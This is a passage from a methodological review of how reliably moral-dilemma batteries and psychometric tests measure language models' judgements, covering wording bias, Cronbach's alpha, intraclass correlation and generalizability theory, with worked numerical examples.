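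These biases were largest where a model's view of the dilemma was closest to neutral. Huang describes this with the formula

$$p_\pm = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance, measured separately by ratings, $m$ is how much the form of the question affects its answers, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. When $s$ is small, even a slight preference produces nearly unanimous answers.

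For a model with $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$ that is neutral about a case ($\theta = 0$), the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, a bias of 0.64. If the model strongly favours one course ($\theta = 0.8$), they are about 0.996 and 0.924, a bias of 0.07. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but in the second its preference is too strong for the wording to make much difference.

A battery of easy cases can therefore make a model look robust when it isn't. Gemini 3 Flash had a small overall bias, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, and according to the formula, its results came from two large pulls in opposite directions. By contrast, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off was close to neutral on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the word "yes" or "no" had little effect on its answers. Batteries like VALUEPRISM, whose makers selected closely balanced dilemmas, use the kind of case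 in which wording is most likely to matter.

Huang also tested the formula on ten new dilemmas, using Haiku 4.5 and fixing the predictions in advance. The average bias due to the word was −0.49, close to the predicted −0.44. But the formula predicted the bias in individual dilemmas poorly, with a correlation of only .20 between predicted and actual bias.

### Ratings and free text

The model gives the ratings used to calculate $\theta$ on a numerical scale, without answering yes or no. It rates how acceptable a course of action is and, in a separate conversation, rates the alternative. If it gave accepting the woman's refusal 7 out of 10 and amputating 4 out of 10, its stance would be 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Taking the difference removes any general tendency to give high ratings. Huang used 24 versions of these questions, which varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), its direction, the wording ("acceptable",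 "right" or "should") and which course of action the model rated.

The models' ratings were fairly coherent across versions. Ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the −1 to 1 scale, while the dilemmas themselves were spread over most of it. Generalizability, here the share of variance due to differences between dilemmas rather than between versions of the question, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across the 23 configurations. (This concerns how consistently one respondent orders the dilemmas, not how reliably a battery distinguishes between respondents.)

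In a typical configuration, run-to-run noise accounted for only about 10% of the variation between versions, so asking one version many times would have done little to reduce that variation.

The ratings could also pick up real disagreements between models. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrifice in a dilemma set in Rwanda at +0.99, while the other models all rated it below zero. Gemini also rated the sacrifice as acceptable when the scale was reversed, so it hadn't misread the scale. It favoured the sacrifice in its written reasons and free-text answers too.

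For the free-text answers, Huang told models that they had to decide and asked for a single course of action in their own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. Two other models then classified each answer. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. Across the 21 configurations tested, the median correlation between the decisions and the ratings was .87. The stance $z$ from the crossed questions matched the decisions equally well.

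Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that these models' answers depend on the dilemma and not only on the form of the question. But methods with a correlation of .87 can still give different verdicts on close cases, so they aren't interchangeable. The dilemmas are also well established, and the models may have seen them in training, which could make their answers more coherent than they would be on new dilemmas.

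### Rewriting everyday conflicts

The studies so far mostly keep the story the same and change the question, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the story. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write nearly 30,000 altered versions of their 2,939 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault, and the researchers compared each verdict with that model's most common verdict on the original post.

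| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | The narrator's age, height and weight | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant detail | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Add support from others | Everyone says the narrator was right | 9.1% |
| Add self-criticism | The narrator feels she "messed up" | 10.5% |
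| Add the other person's history | She always expects others to pay | 10.6% |
| Add self-justification | The narrator sees nothing wrong in what he did | 11.0% |
| Add criticism from others | Most people say the narrator overreacted | 11.6% |
| Add an admission | The narrator has reacted this way before | 12.1% |
| Keep the first person but remove the forum's language | The post now asks "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
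| Change to the third person | The narrator becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

Many of these changes in verdict were substantial. Across all the alterations, 58% of them reversed whether the model blamed the narrator.

The first three alterations changed 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard this as largely noise, because a model's three runs on an unaltered post failed to match about as often on average. But three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new answer has to differ from their majority verdict. If a model wavers between two verdicts on a post, the new answer will differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs fail to match. GPT-4.1's runs failed to match on 3.9% of posts, so noise alone would change about 1.3% to 2.6% of its verdicts. The first three alterations changed 7.3%, so they seem to have had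 some effect on GPT-4.1, though a much smaller one than changing the narrator's point of view.

To test fairly whether entropy predicts sensitivity to rewording, van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured entropy on 14 runs of the original post and counted changes against a separate run. The correlation was positive for every model, from .23 for GPT-4.1 to .49 for DeepSeek V3. The predicted chance that an alteration would change the verdict rose from 15% to 25%, depending on the model, at a normalized entropy of 0.05 to between 35% and 55% at 0.4. Repeating a question is therefore an easy way to find cases that are likely to be sensitive to wording, but it will miss some, since even nearly unanimous verdicts had a considerable chance of changing.

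### Which alterations were really equivalent?

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all preserved the core conflict. This doesn't show that the altered posts were equivalent to the originals, because a post can keep the same conflict and still contain different evidence about who is to blame.

The clearest examples are the additions in the middle of the table. A reader could reasonably blame the narrator more after learning that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way." Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge this, and it means the 9% to 12% of verdicts that changed can't all count as errors. Some changes are still hard to defend. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When his closing question became a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models went from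 blaming nobody to blaming him. His confidence is some evidence about him, but very little about whether he should have questioned her choice.

Even the minor alterations were sometimes relevant. The sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight came from a post about body image, where a reader might well want to know those facts.

The point-of-view changes had the largest effect, so it matters most whether those versions were equivalent to the originals, and there are reasons to doubt it. In one example, "my ex" became "their partner" and "he" was removed, so readers could no longer tell the other person's gender or that the narrator had described the relationship as over. The phrase "the main person" is also odd enough to make the story read differently. The first-person version replaced the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?", but someone can be at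 fault for an accident without having behaved like an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that changing the point of view can subtly alter how intentions and social distance come across.

The most clearly equivalent prompts in the study contained the same post and differed in whether the instructions were in the user's message or in the system prompt, a separate text for standing instructions. On 100 unaltered posts, moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. The rate was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts had been the most repeatable of the four models. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, but that request is less clearly equivalent because a language model's verdict depends on the text it has already written, which then includes the explanation.

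Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such changes to the instructions matter more than changes to the story. But the two sets of figures come from different samples. For the tests of instructions, they selected equal numbers of posts with each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained a larger share of posts on which any change was likely to alter the verdict.

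Giving the models a post with no instructions had the largest effect, changing 55% of verdicts. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and many replies offered support or practical advice instead of a judgement. Huang found that free-text answers agreed with ratings, but those models had to choose a course of action. A model with no instructions has to work out what the user wants, so its reply may be weak evidence of the verdict it would give if asked.

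### What one wording can support

A test that words each case only one way can't establish how a respondent tends to answer such cases. Repeating the test won't help, because the same wording affects every run, and neither will adding cases that share the same form. For example, a tendency to answer "no" would lower the score on 500 vignettes as much as on 50.

Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to response-form biases. On the ordinary opposite-question test, Sonnet 4.5 is the most biased configuration in Huang's battery and Luna is one of the least, but their positions nearly reverse on the test for verdict attachment. If two models differ by ten points on a battery with one wording, their response-form biases alone could explain the difference.

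The simplest remedy is to ask each question in both directions, vary the order of the printed choices and report both $z$ and $b$. Mitsuyama and colleagues could have phrased half their questions as "Should the doctor refrain from this?" If Llama-3-8B's many noes came from caution, it would have answered yes to these. Another option is to let models answer in prose, as Chandak and colleagues did in VALUEPRISM, which they also tested with paraphrased cases. Models then don't have to answer with a particular word or letter, but the order of the printed choices can still affect their answers.

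Averaging over forms gives a better estimate of the model's stance, but not of how it will answer one particular question. In the earlier example, where $z$ was 0.2 and $b$ was 0.6, a hospital whose software only asks "Do you approve?" would see 90% acceptance. Readers of a report that gives only the average would not see this.

Oh and Demberg argue that the sensitivity to wording they found shows that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That reasonably describes a model that picks "(B)" whoever is in danger, at least in that test, but failing with one response format doesn't show that a model has no judgement to measure. Sonnet 4.5 said no to nearly every question in Huang's yes/no format, yet its ratings distinguished consistently between the same dilemmas, and its free-text answers agreed with the ratings. People's answers also depend on presentation, and even philosophers'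 verdicts can vary with the order in which they read cases, but few would conclude that people have no moral judgements.

A model can give consistent ratings overall and still lack a settled judgement on some close cases, where its answers vary from run to run and with the wording. For those cases, reporting that the model had no settled verdict is more accurate than reporting the verdict that one wording produced.

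## Internal consistency across different cases

Internal consistency is the degree to which respondents who score high on one vignette also score high on the others. Suppose doctors read about the feverish woman who refuses an amputation, a man who refuses a blood transfusion, and a patient who wants to leave hospital too early. If doctors who follow the woman's wishes also tend to follow the wishes of the other two patients, the three answers seem to have something in common. Unlike repeatability, internal consistency can't be calculated for a single respondent, because it depends on differences between respondents.

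### Cronbach's alpha

Internal consistency is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. A researcher could split a battery in half, score each half separately and check whether the same respondents score high on both, but the result would depend on the split. Alpha therefore averages over all the possible splits, as *We Can Do Better* explains. Cronbach also described alpha as an estimate of the correlation to expect between two tests drawn at random from one pool of similar items. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, thinks researchers should take this description more seriously.

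For a battery of $k$ vignettes, where $X_i$ is the score on vignette $i$, the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{total}})}\right).$$

Here are four imaginary doctors, who get a point each time they follow the patient's wishes:

| Doctor | Amputation | Transfusion | Early discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
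| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variances of the three columns are 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.625. The variance of the totals is 1.25, so alpha is $\frac{3}{2}(1 - 0.625/1.25) = .75$.

The totals vary so much because the doctors who score points on one vignette tend to score them on the others too. If the answers to the three vignettes were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the variances of the three vignette scores, and alpha would be 0. Alpha is negative when a high score on one vignette tends to go with low scores on the others.

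If all the vignettes have the same variance, the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of vignettes. (In the example it is about .50, which gives almost the same alpha even though the variances differ slightly.) This version shows that alpha depends on the number of vignettes as well as on how closely they are related. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect of length directly. If a researcher makes a battery $m$ times as long by adding similar cases, alpha becomes

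$$\alpha_m = \frac{m\alpha}{1 + (m-1)\alpha}.$$

Doubling the doctors' battery to six vignettes would raise alpha from .75 to .86.

### A hundred and fifty everyday scenarios

Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, asked 25 people in Tehran, mostly health care professionals and other hospital staff, to rate 150 short scenarios that American researchers had developed. The scenarios describe ordinary events, such as lending money to a struggling friend, and fall into ten categories. Participants rated each one on 13 seven-point scales, including harm, illegality and moral appropriateness. The researchers compared these ratings with American results that an earlier team had published.

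Alpha for the 150 scenarios was .96, which sounds as if people's answers to different scenarios were closely related. Solving the formula for the average correlation shows otherwise:

$$\bar r = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k-1)\alpha} = \frac{.96}{150 - 149 \times .96} \approx .14.$$

A correlation of .14 means that a person's rating of one scenario accounts for about 2% of the variance in ratings of another. The total over 150 scenarios is reliable because there are so many of them. With the same average correlation, alpha would be only .62 for ten scenarios and .45 for five.

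The researchers also made a short form with four scenarios from each category. Spearman-Brown predicts an alpha of .87 for 40 scenarios, and the reported figure is .895. Within the categories, the results are more mixed:

| Category | Alpha, 15 scenarios | Predicted for 4 | Reported for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | .904 | .72 | .533 |
| Guilty | .826 | .56 | .486 |
| Honest | .878 | .66 | .602 |
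| Hurtful to someone | .897 | .70 | .713 |
| Lied | .894 | .69 | .619 |
| Regretful | .877 | .66 | .653 |
| Sneaky | .917 | .75 | .728 |
| Tempted | .893 | .69 | .673 |
| Took something | .944 | .82 | .818 |
| Unfaithful | .966 | .88 | .866 |

The long categories may not all have 15 scenarios. According to the methods section, the researchers excluded four scenarios as incompatible with Iranian culture, one of them about compassion, but the results still describe 15 per category. With 14 compassion scenarios, the prediction would be .73, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

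Yazdanpanah and colleagues say they expected low alphas in the short categories because each has so few scenarios. That explains the drop in most categories, but not in compassion, where alpha fell well below the prediction. The way they shortened the battery probably contributed. They used factor analysis to sort the scenarios into groups that tend to go together, then took one scenario from each of four groups. The chosen scenarios therefore had less in common than the originals, and the average correlation in the compassion category fell from about .39 to .22. Chance may also have contributed, since with 25 people the 95% interval around compassion's alpha of .533 runs roughly from .1 to .8.

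The paper doesn't specify which of the 13 ratings the alphas describe. A high alpha for moral appropriateness would mean that some people were generally more lenient than others, while one for emotional intensity would mean that some generally reacted more strongly.

### What a high alpha leaves open

A high alpha doesn't show that the vignettes measure one thing. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites an example of a scale with three unrelated dimensions, where items within each dimension correlate at .30. Alpha is .28 with six items and .64 with 18. By the same arithmetic, it would reach .94 with 150 items, not far below the figure for the everyday scenarios, even though the total would still combine three unrelated dimensions.

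The Tehran data contain a hint of such a mixture. When the researchers applied factor analysis to the ten categories, honesty and compassion formed one group and the eight other categories formed another, with little correlation between the two. (This analysis drew on all 13 kinds of rating, so it isn't a direct check on the alpha of .96.)

Ellis cites a survey in which 80% of 534 authors in leading journals drew the wrong conclusion from an alpha, apparently because they took it as evidence of a single dimension. He would ban the term "internal consistency" as a name for alpha because it encourages this mistake. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, disagree with Ellis about how best to interpret alpha, but they also reject this use of it.

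A high alpha also does not show that the vignettes measure a value. In the battery of twenty vignettes where the patient's wish is always Choice 1, if half the models tested always pick the first choice and the other half always pick the second, their answers to any two vignettes will correlate perfectly and alpha will be exactly 1. If the researcher then moves the wish to Choice 2 in ten of the vignettes, every model will score 10 out of 20, and the totals will no longer differ.

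Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 29 measures of personality and risk-taking to 56 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-5.4, at temperature 0. Some measures balanced items such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool", while others had few or no opposite items. On measures with few or no opposite items, the models' alpha, a measure of internal consistency, ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero and alpha turned negative, reaching −.52 on one task. People answered less consistently than the models on the one-directional measures and more consistently on the balanced ones.

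The models differed mainly in which end of the scale they tended to choose, whatever the item was about. Five gave the same number for all 300 items of the personality test. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the others but still showed the pattern. Meyer and colleagues didn't test moral vignettes, but a set of vignettes whose "yes" answers all favour the same value could have the same problem.

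*MindShift* (2025) shows how easily researchers can read too much into alpha. It gave language models the MMPI, a long-established clinical personality inventory, and found alphas mostly around .8, as in people. It counted these among its reasons for calling the test valid for models. Other evidence in the paper is more relevant to validity, such as scores that moved in the expected direction when prompts described a particular personality. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that unusually high consistency can signal a problem, because a model may be continuing a coherent story about itself instead of answering each item separately.

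*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, goes further and argues that alpha describes the questionnaire more than the respondent. Its comparison included a statistical simulation with no language model. Such a simulation can reproduce the correlations between human answers without having any of the attitudes the questionnaire is meant to measure.

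Alpha is calculated from a single session, so it can't show whether answers are stable over time. *The moral justification scale* describes a test with six vignettes that gives each person one score for care, meaning concern for relationships, and another for justice. The care score had a higher alpha than the justice score (.75 versus .64) but was less stable over about two weeks, with a retest correlation of .61 versus .69. Both differences are small.

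### When low alpha is expected

A low alpha is a problem when a set of vignettes is used to give each respondent a single total score. If one doctor scores 15 out of 20 for respecting patients' wishes and another scores 11, a low alpha means that the second might well have outscored the first on twenty other vignettes of the same kind. Adding vignettes would help, as would removing those that measure something else.

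Respondents with perfectly steady priorities can still produce a low alpha on a battery that sets several values against each other. For example, one vignette might oppose autonomy to beneficence, a second autonomy to justice, and a third beneficence to justice. Six doctors might each rank the three values differently, covering all six possible rankings, and always choose the option that serves the higher-ranked value.

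If the doctors get a point whenever they choose the value named first, alpha is .27. If the same answers are rescored so that the point in the second vignette goes to justice instead of autonomy, alpha becomes −3. The doctors' totals range from 0 to 3 under the first scoring, but under the second every doctor gets either 1 or 2, so the totals vary less than they would if the answers were unrelated. Neither alpha measures how consistent the doctors are, because choosing the first-named value isn't a trait that people have to different degrees.

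VALUEPRISM is a battery of this kind, so a low alpha across its raw choices wouldn't show that it is unreliable. A researcher would need to estimate each value's weight separately and then check how reliable those weights are.

When a battery has only a few mixed cases, alpha also depends heavily on which cases it includes. Ellis simulated 1,000 tests, each with five items picked at random from a pool that covered two unrelated dimensions. Even with 10,000 simulated respondents per test, alpha ranged from .16 to .75. Many batteries for language models are about this short, and few have nearly as many respondents.

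### Who counts as a respondent?

In studies of people, each row in the table of scores is a person, but researchers studying models have filled the rows in several ways, so the resulting alphas measure different things.

*AuAu* (2026), which measures agreement with authoritarian statements, ran 17 models ten times each and entered each run as its own row, for 170 rows in total. However, repeated runs of the same model aren't separate respondents. Copying each row ten times would leave alpha unchanged, but counting the copies as separate respondents would make its confidence interval much too narrow. The runs in *AuAu* aren't exact copies, but its intervals are probably too narrow for the same reason.

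*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calculated alpha within each model, using one row of data for each combination of settings or each persona given in the prompt. A high alpha in this design means that the model's answers to different items shift together when its instructions change. For example, a model told to act as an anxious person might agree with every item about worrying, but the differences between rows would come from the instructions.

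Neither approach suits a battery that starts a new conversation for every answer, as VALUEPRISM does. The third run of the amputation vignette is unrelated to the third run of the transfusion vignette except by number, so an alpha calculated from one model's runs would be around zero however firm the model's views were. If the model never changed its answer to a vignette between runs, there would be no variance and alpha would be undefined.

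The remaining option is to count each model once, as Meyer and colleagues did. They treated different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents because developers train them separately, but they say it is still unclear what makes a model an individual. Models in the same family share much of their training data and methods, and even models from rival companies learn from overlapping text. Fifty-six models therefore provide less information than 56 unrelated people would, and most studies of moral vignettes test far fewer models.

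A single unusual model can then determine the result. In 12 of the Mitsuyama cases, only Llama-3-8B said no. An alpha calculated from the five models' majority answers to those cases would be exactly 1, but it would reflect only that model's many noes.

### The intraclass correlation

A related statistic, the intraclass correlation or ICC, expresses consistency as a share of variance. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by that variance plus the unwanted variance. Suppose that a table has a row for each respondent and a column for each case, and that the researcher is interested in differences between respondents. There are two common versions:

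$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between respondents, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between the case averages, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. If every respondent scores exactly one point higher on case B than on case A, the consistency ICC is 1, because the respondents keep their relative positions. The agreement ICC is lower, because it counts the difference between the cases as error. Replacing $\bar r$ with the consistency ICC in the formula for $k$ cases gives Cronbach's alpha.

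If all the respondents get nearly the same score, $\sigma_r^2$ is close to zero, and even small random errors will make both versions of the ICC low.

### Does a coefficient above .90 show rigid reasoning?

For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku; GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B; DeepSeek V3.1 and R1; Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B; Ministral 8B; and four versions of Qwen3 (235B Thinking, 80B, 32B and 30B Coder). Each model answered three times under each of three prompts. Another language model assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment (Stage 1), through upholding law and social order (Stage 4), to following universal principles (Stage 6).

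Kasat and colleagues report that about 86% of the responses were at Stage 5 or 6, whereas about half of human adults' reasoning is at Stage 4. They also report an ICC above .90 for every model across the six dilemmas. They call this consistency "near-robotic" and take it as evidence that models reproduce the language of mature moral reasoning without responding to the particular problem.

The paper describes the coefficient in incompatible ways, so its meaning is unclear. According to the appendix, it is the consistency version, with models as the rows and dilemmas as the columns. This version gives one figure for the whole table, not one for each model. A high figure would mean that the models kept their relative positions from dilemma to dilemma. It could not show that the dilemma made no difference, because the calculation leaves out differences between columns. If some models reasoned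 at Stage 4 and others at Stage 5 about one dilemma, and all of them reasoned exactly one stage higher about another, the coefficient would still be 1.

The main text instead describes a separate coefficient for each model. The natural way to calculate it would be to use dilemmas as rows and repeated responses as columns. But a high value would then mean that the model's stage differed between dilemmas and stayed the same when it answered the same dilemma again, which is close to the opposite of rigidity.

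The reported ICCs are hard to reconcile with the scores. Qwen3-32B received Stage 5 every time and Qwen3-235B received Stage 6 every time, so an ICC for either model alone would be zero divided by zero. With models as the rows, the averages run from 5.00 to 6.00 and have a variance of about 0.07. An ICC above .90 requires the leftover variance to be less than a ninth of that, so a model's scores would typically have to fall within a tenth of a stage of the expected pattern. But the scoring model assigned whole stages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 5.56 came from a mixture of fives and sixes. Averaging over prompts and repeats would reduce this variation, but probably not enough.

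The appendix also contradicts the claim directly. One chart caption specifies the agreement version of the ICC and calls DeepSeek V3.1's value "notably low", although the main text reports values above .90 for every model.

Using a language model as the scorer adds another difficulty. Kasat and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 gave similar average scores (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but the three could still have scored individual responses differently. And if all three tend to give a five or a six to anything that mentions rights and dignity, their scores will hide differences between dilemmas that a human reader might notice. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the scorers may respond to this kind of language, and recommend checking the scores against human ratings. They also argue that a uniform tendency to score too high couldn't produce the ICC result, but this is only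 weak reassurance because there are doubts about that result.

These problems don't undermine the simpler finding that the average stage hardly depended on the dilemma, ranging from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. But this isn't strong evidence of rigidity either. Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, explain that under Kohlberg's theory a person should reason at the same stage in different situations, and that researchers applying the theory generally merge Stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues reply that people are much less consistent in practice, with ICCs usually well below .60. That would make the models unusual, but a respondent can give the same general type of reason in two cases and still pay close attention to their differences.

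The models' choices depended on the dilemma. Nearly all chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and broken-promise cases, and nearly all chose to follow it in a case about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They were more divided on the other two cases.

### When the justification and the choice don't match

Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each justification with the action the model chose. The two were fairly strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of .61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models combined Stage 5 or 6 justifications with actions the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and regard it as a failure of logic.

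A model is inconsistent if it argues for one action and then chooses another, but a difference in stages doesn't establish that this happened. As Elm and Weber explain, Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give for an action. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that could save his dying wife. A respondent could oppose the theft for a low-stage reason, such as that Heinz might go to prison, or for a higher-stage reason, such as that everyone has a duty to respect fair laws.

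One of the paper's charts labels rule-breaking as the "principled" choice. By that standard, a model that told a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy would seem to have a high-stage justification and a low-stage action, even though the justification supports the action. A better test would identify which action each justification supports, without reference to stages, and count how often the model chose a different one.

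## Variation from case to case

Two doctors could each follow the patient's wishes in 12 of 20 vignettes and still disagree about ten of them, if each followed the patient in five cases where the other didn't. Their total scores would be identical, and Cronbach's alpha would count the ten disagreements as noise, even though both doctors might have good reasons for their answers and give the same ones next month. Models could differ in the same way. In the audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes equally often, but not necessarily in the same cases. Researchers split the variance in a set of answers into parts to find out how much of it comes from consistent differences over particular cases.

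### Four sources of variance

Suppose a group of doctors rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to follow the patient's wishes in each of several vignettes, and rate every vignette more than once. Their ratings can vary for four reasons, shown here with made-up variances that add up to 1:

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Some doctors give higher ratings than others across all the cases | 0.10 |
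| Case | Some cases get higher ratings from everyone | 0.30 |
| Respondent-by-case | Doctors differ about particular cases in ways their general tendencies don't explain | 0.50 |
| Run | The same doctor rates the same case differently when asked again | 0.10 |

Say the average of all the ratings is 4. One doctor averages 4.5, so she is half a point more inclined than her colleagues to follow patients' wishes. The amputation vignette averages 3, a point below the typical case. From these two facts, one would expect her to rate it 3.5. If her ratings of that vignette actually average 5 over many repeats, the extra 1.5 points are case-specific variation, because they don't carry over to the other vignettes. If she gives it a 6 on one occasion, the last point is run-to-run variation. In symbols, the rating that respondent $r$ gives case $c$ on run $k$ is

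$$X_{rck} = \mu + \nu_r + \nu_c + \nu_{rc} + \nu_{rck},$$

which here is $6 = 4 + 0.5 - 1 + 1.5 + 1$.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach (of Cronbach's alpha) and his colleagues set out in 1972, is the standard method for estimating the variance of each of these terms. It starts from quantities called mean squares. The mean square for respondents, for example, is the variance of their average scores multiplied by the number of ratings behind each average. Case-specific and run-to-run variation inflate this figure, so the researcher subtracts them:

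$$\hat\sigma_{rc}^2 = \frac{MS_{rc} - MS_{\text{run}}}{n_k}, \qquad \hat\sigma_r^2 = \frac{MS_r - MS_{rc}}{n_c\, n_k}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of cases and $n_k$ is the number of runs of each case. With ten cases and three runs of each, mean squares of 4.60 for respondents, 1.60 for respondent-by-case and 0.10 for runs would give the variances in the table: $(1.60 - 0.10)/3 = 0.50$ for respondent-by-case and $(4.60 - 1.60)/30 = 0.10$ for respondents.

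### Why reruns cannot replace cases

Once researchers have the variances, they can work out how reliable a battery of any size would be. If everyone answers the same cases and the aim is to rank the respondents, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{rc}^2}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n_c\, n_k}}.$$

For a single answer to a single case, this is $0.10/(0.10 + 0.50 + 0.10) = 0.14$. (The average correlation between the everyday scenarios in the Tehran study was also about .14, so the made-up variances aren't outlandish.) Other designs give these results:

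| Cases | Runs of each | Answers per respondent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.89 |

Running the ten cases a hundred times each raises the coefficient only from 0.63 to 0.67, while running 50 cases once each gives 0.89 with a twentieth as many answers. This is because reruns shrink only the last term of the formula, which was already small. They show very precisely how a respondent answers those ten cases, but the respondent might have scored quite differently on ten others.

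The case variance of 0.30 doesn't appear in the formula, because a hard case lowers everyone's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. It matters if respondents answer different cases, or if the researcher wants to interpret a score on its own, such as "follows the patient's wishes 75% of the time". The denominator then also includes $\sigma_c^2/n_c$, and the coefficient falls to 0.53 for ten cases and 0.85 for 50. The consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation differ in the same way.

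The formula also assumes the cases are a random sample of the ones the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, but people who build batteries usually pick cases by hand. A coefficient of 0.89 on 50 closely balanced dilemmas would apply at most to other closely balanced dilemmas, not to medical decisions in general.

### Complications with language models

A researcher who runs each case only once can't tell whether a surprising answer reflects the case itself or variation between runs. Educational researchers made this mistake with school science tests. In *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, they report that they had blamed unreliable scores on the choice of tasks until Cronbach and others pointed out that pupils usually did each task only once. Some of a pupil's apparent difficulty with a particular task might have disappeared on another day.

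Software that saves a language model's answers can make the model look more consistent than it is. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied generalizability theory to general benchmarks that use language models as judges. At first, 99.8% of his repeated requests returned an identical stored reply because the service that relayed them was saving answers, so the measured run variance was zero. A study of vignettes that used such a service would wrongly conclude that every model was perfectly repeatable.

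Wordings and scorers also add variance, which extra cases don't reduce. Suppose every vignette in the worked example uses the same wording, and respondents also differ in how they react to that wording, with a variance of 0.05. The coefficient then can't exceed $0.10/(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67$, however many cases are used. Anand found such a limit when a single language model did the scoring. On the MT-Bench benchmark, he estimated it at 0.60 using nine judges of mixed quality and 0.80 using only the six current ones. The same problem could affect the moral stages that Kasat and colleagues had a language model assign.

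The coefficient also depends on how much the respondents differ from each other, and current models may not differ much. When Anand restricted his comparison to ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of his four sets of questions. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and found that the models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled human experts' ratings. Neither study was about ethics. If the respondent variance in the worked example were 0.02 instead of 0.10, 50 cases would give a coefficient of 0.63, and reaching 0.80 would take 120 cases.

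A low coefficient in that situation doesn't mean that the individual scores are less precise. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a test could detect. This is $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the sum of the last two terms in the coefficient's denominator. In the worked example, it is 0.68 points with ten cases and 0.30 with 50, however similar the respondents are. The standard deviation between respondents is 0.32 points, so ten cases would be too few to distinguish most pairs of respondents.

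### Case specificity in medicine

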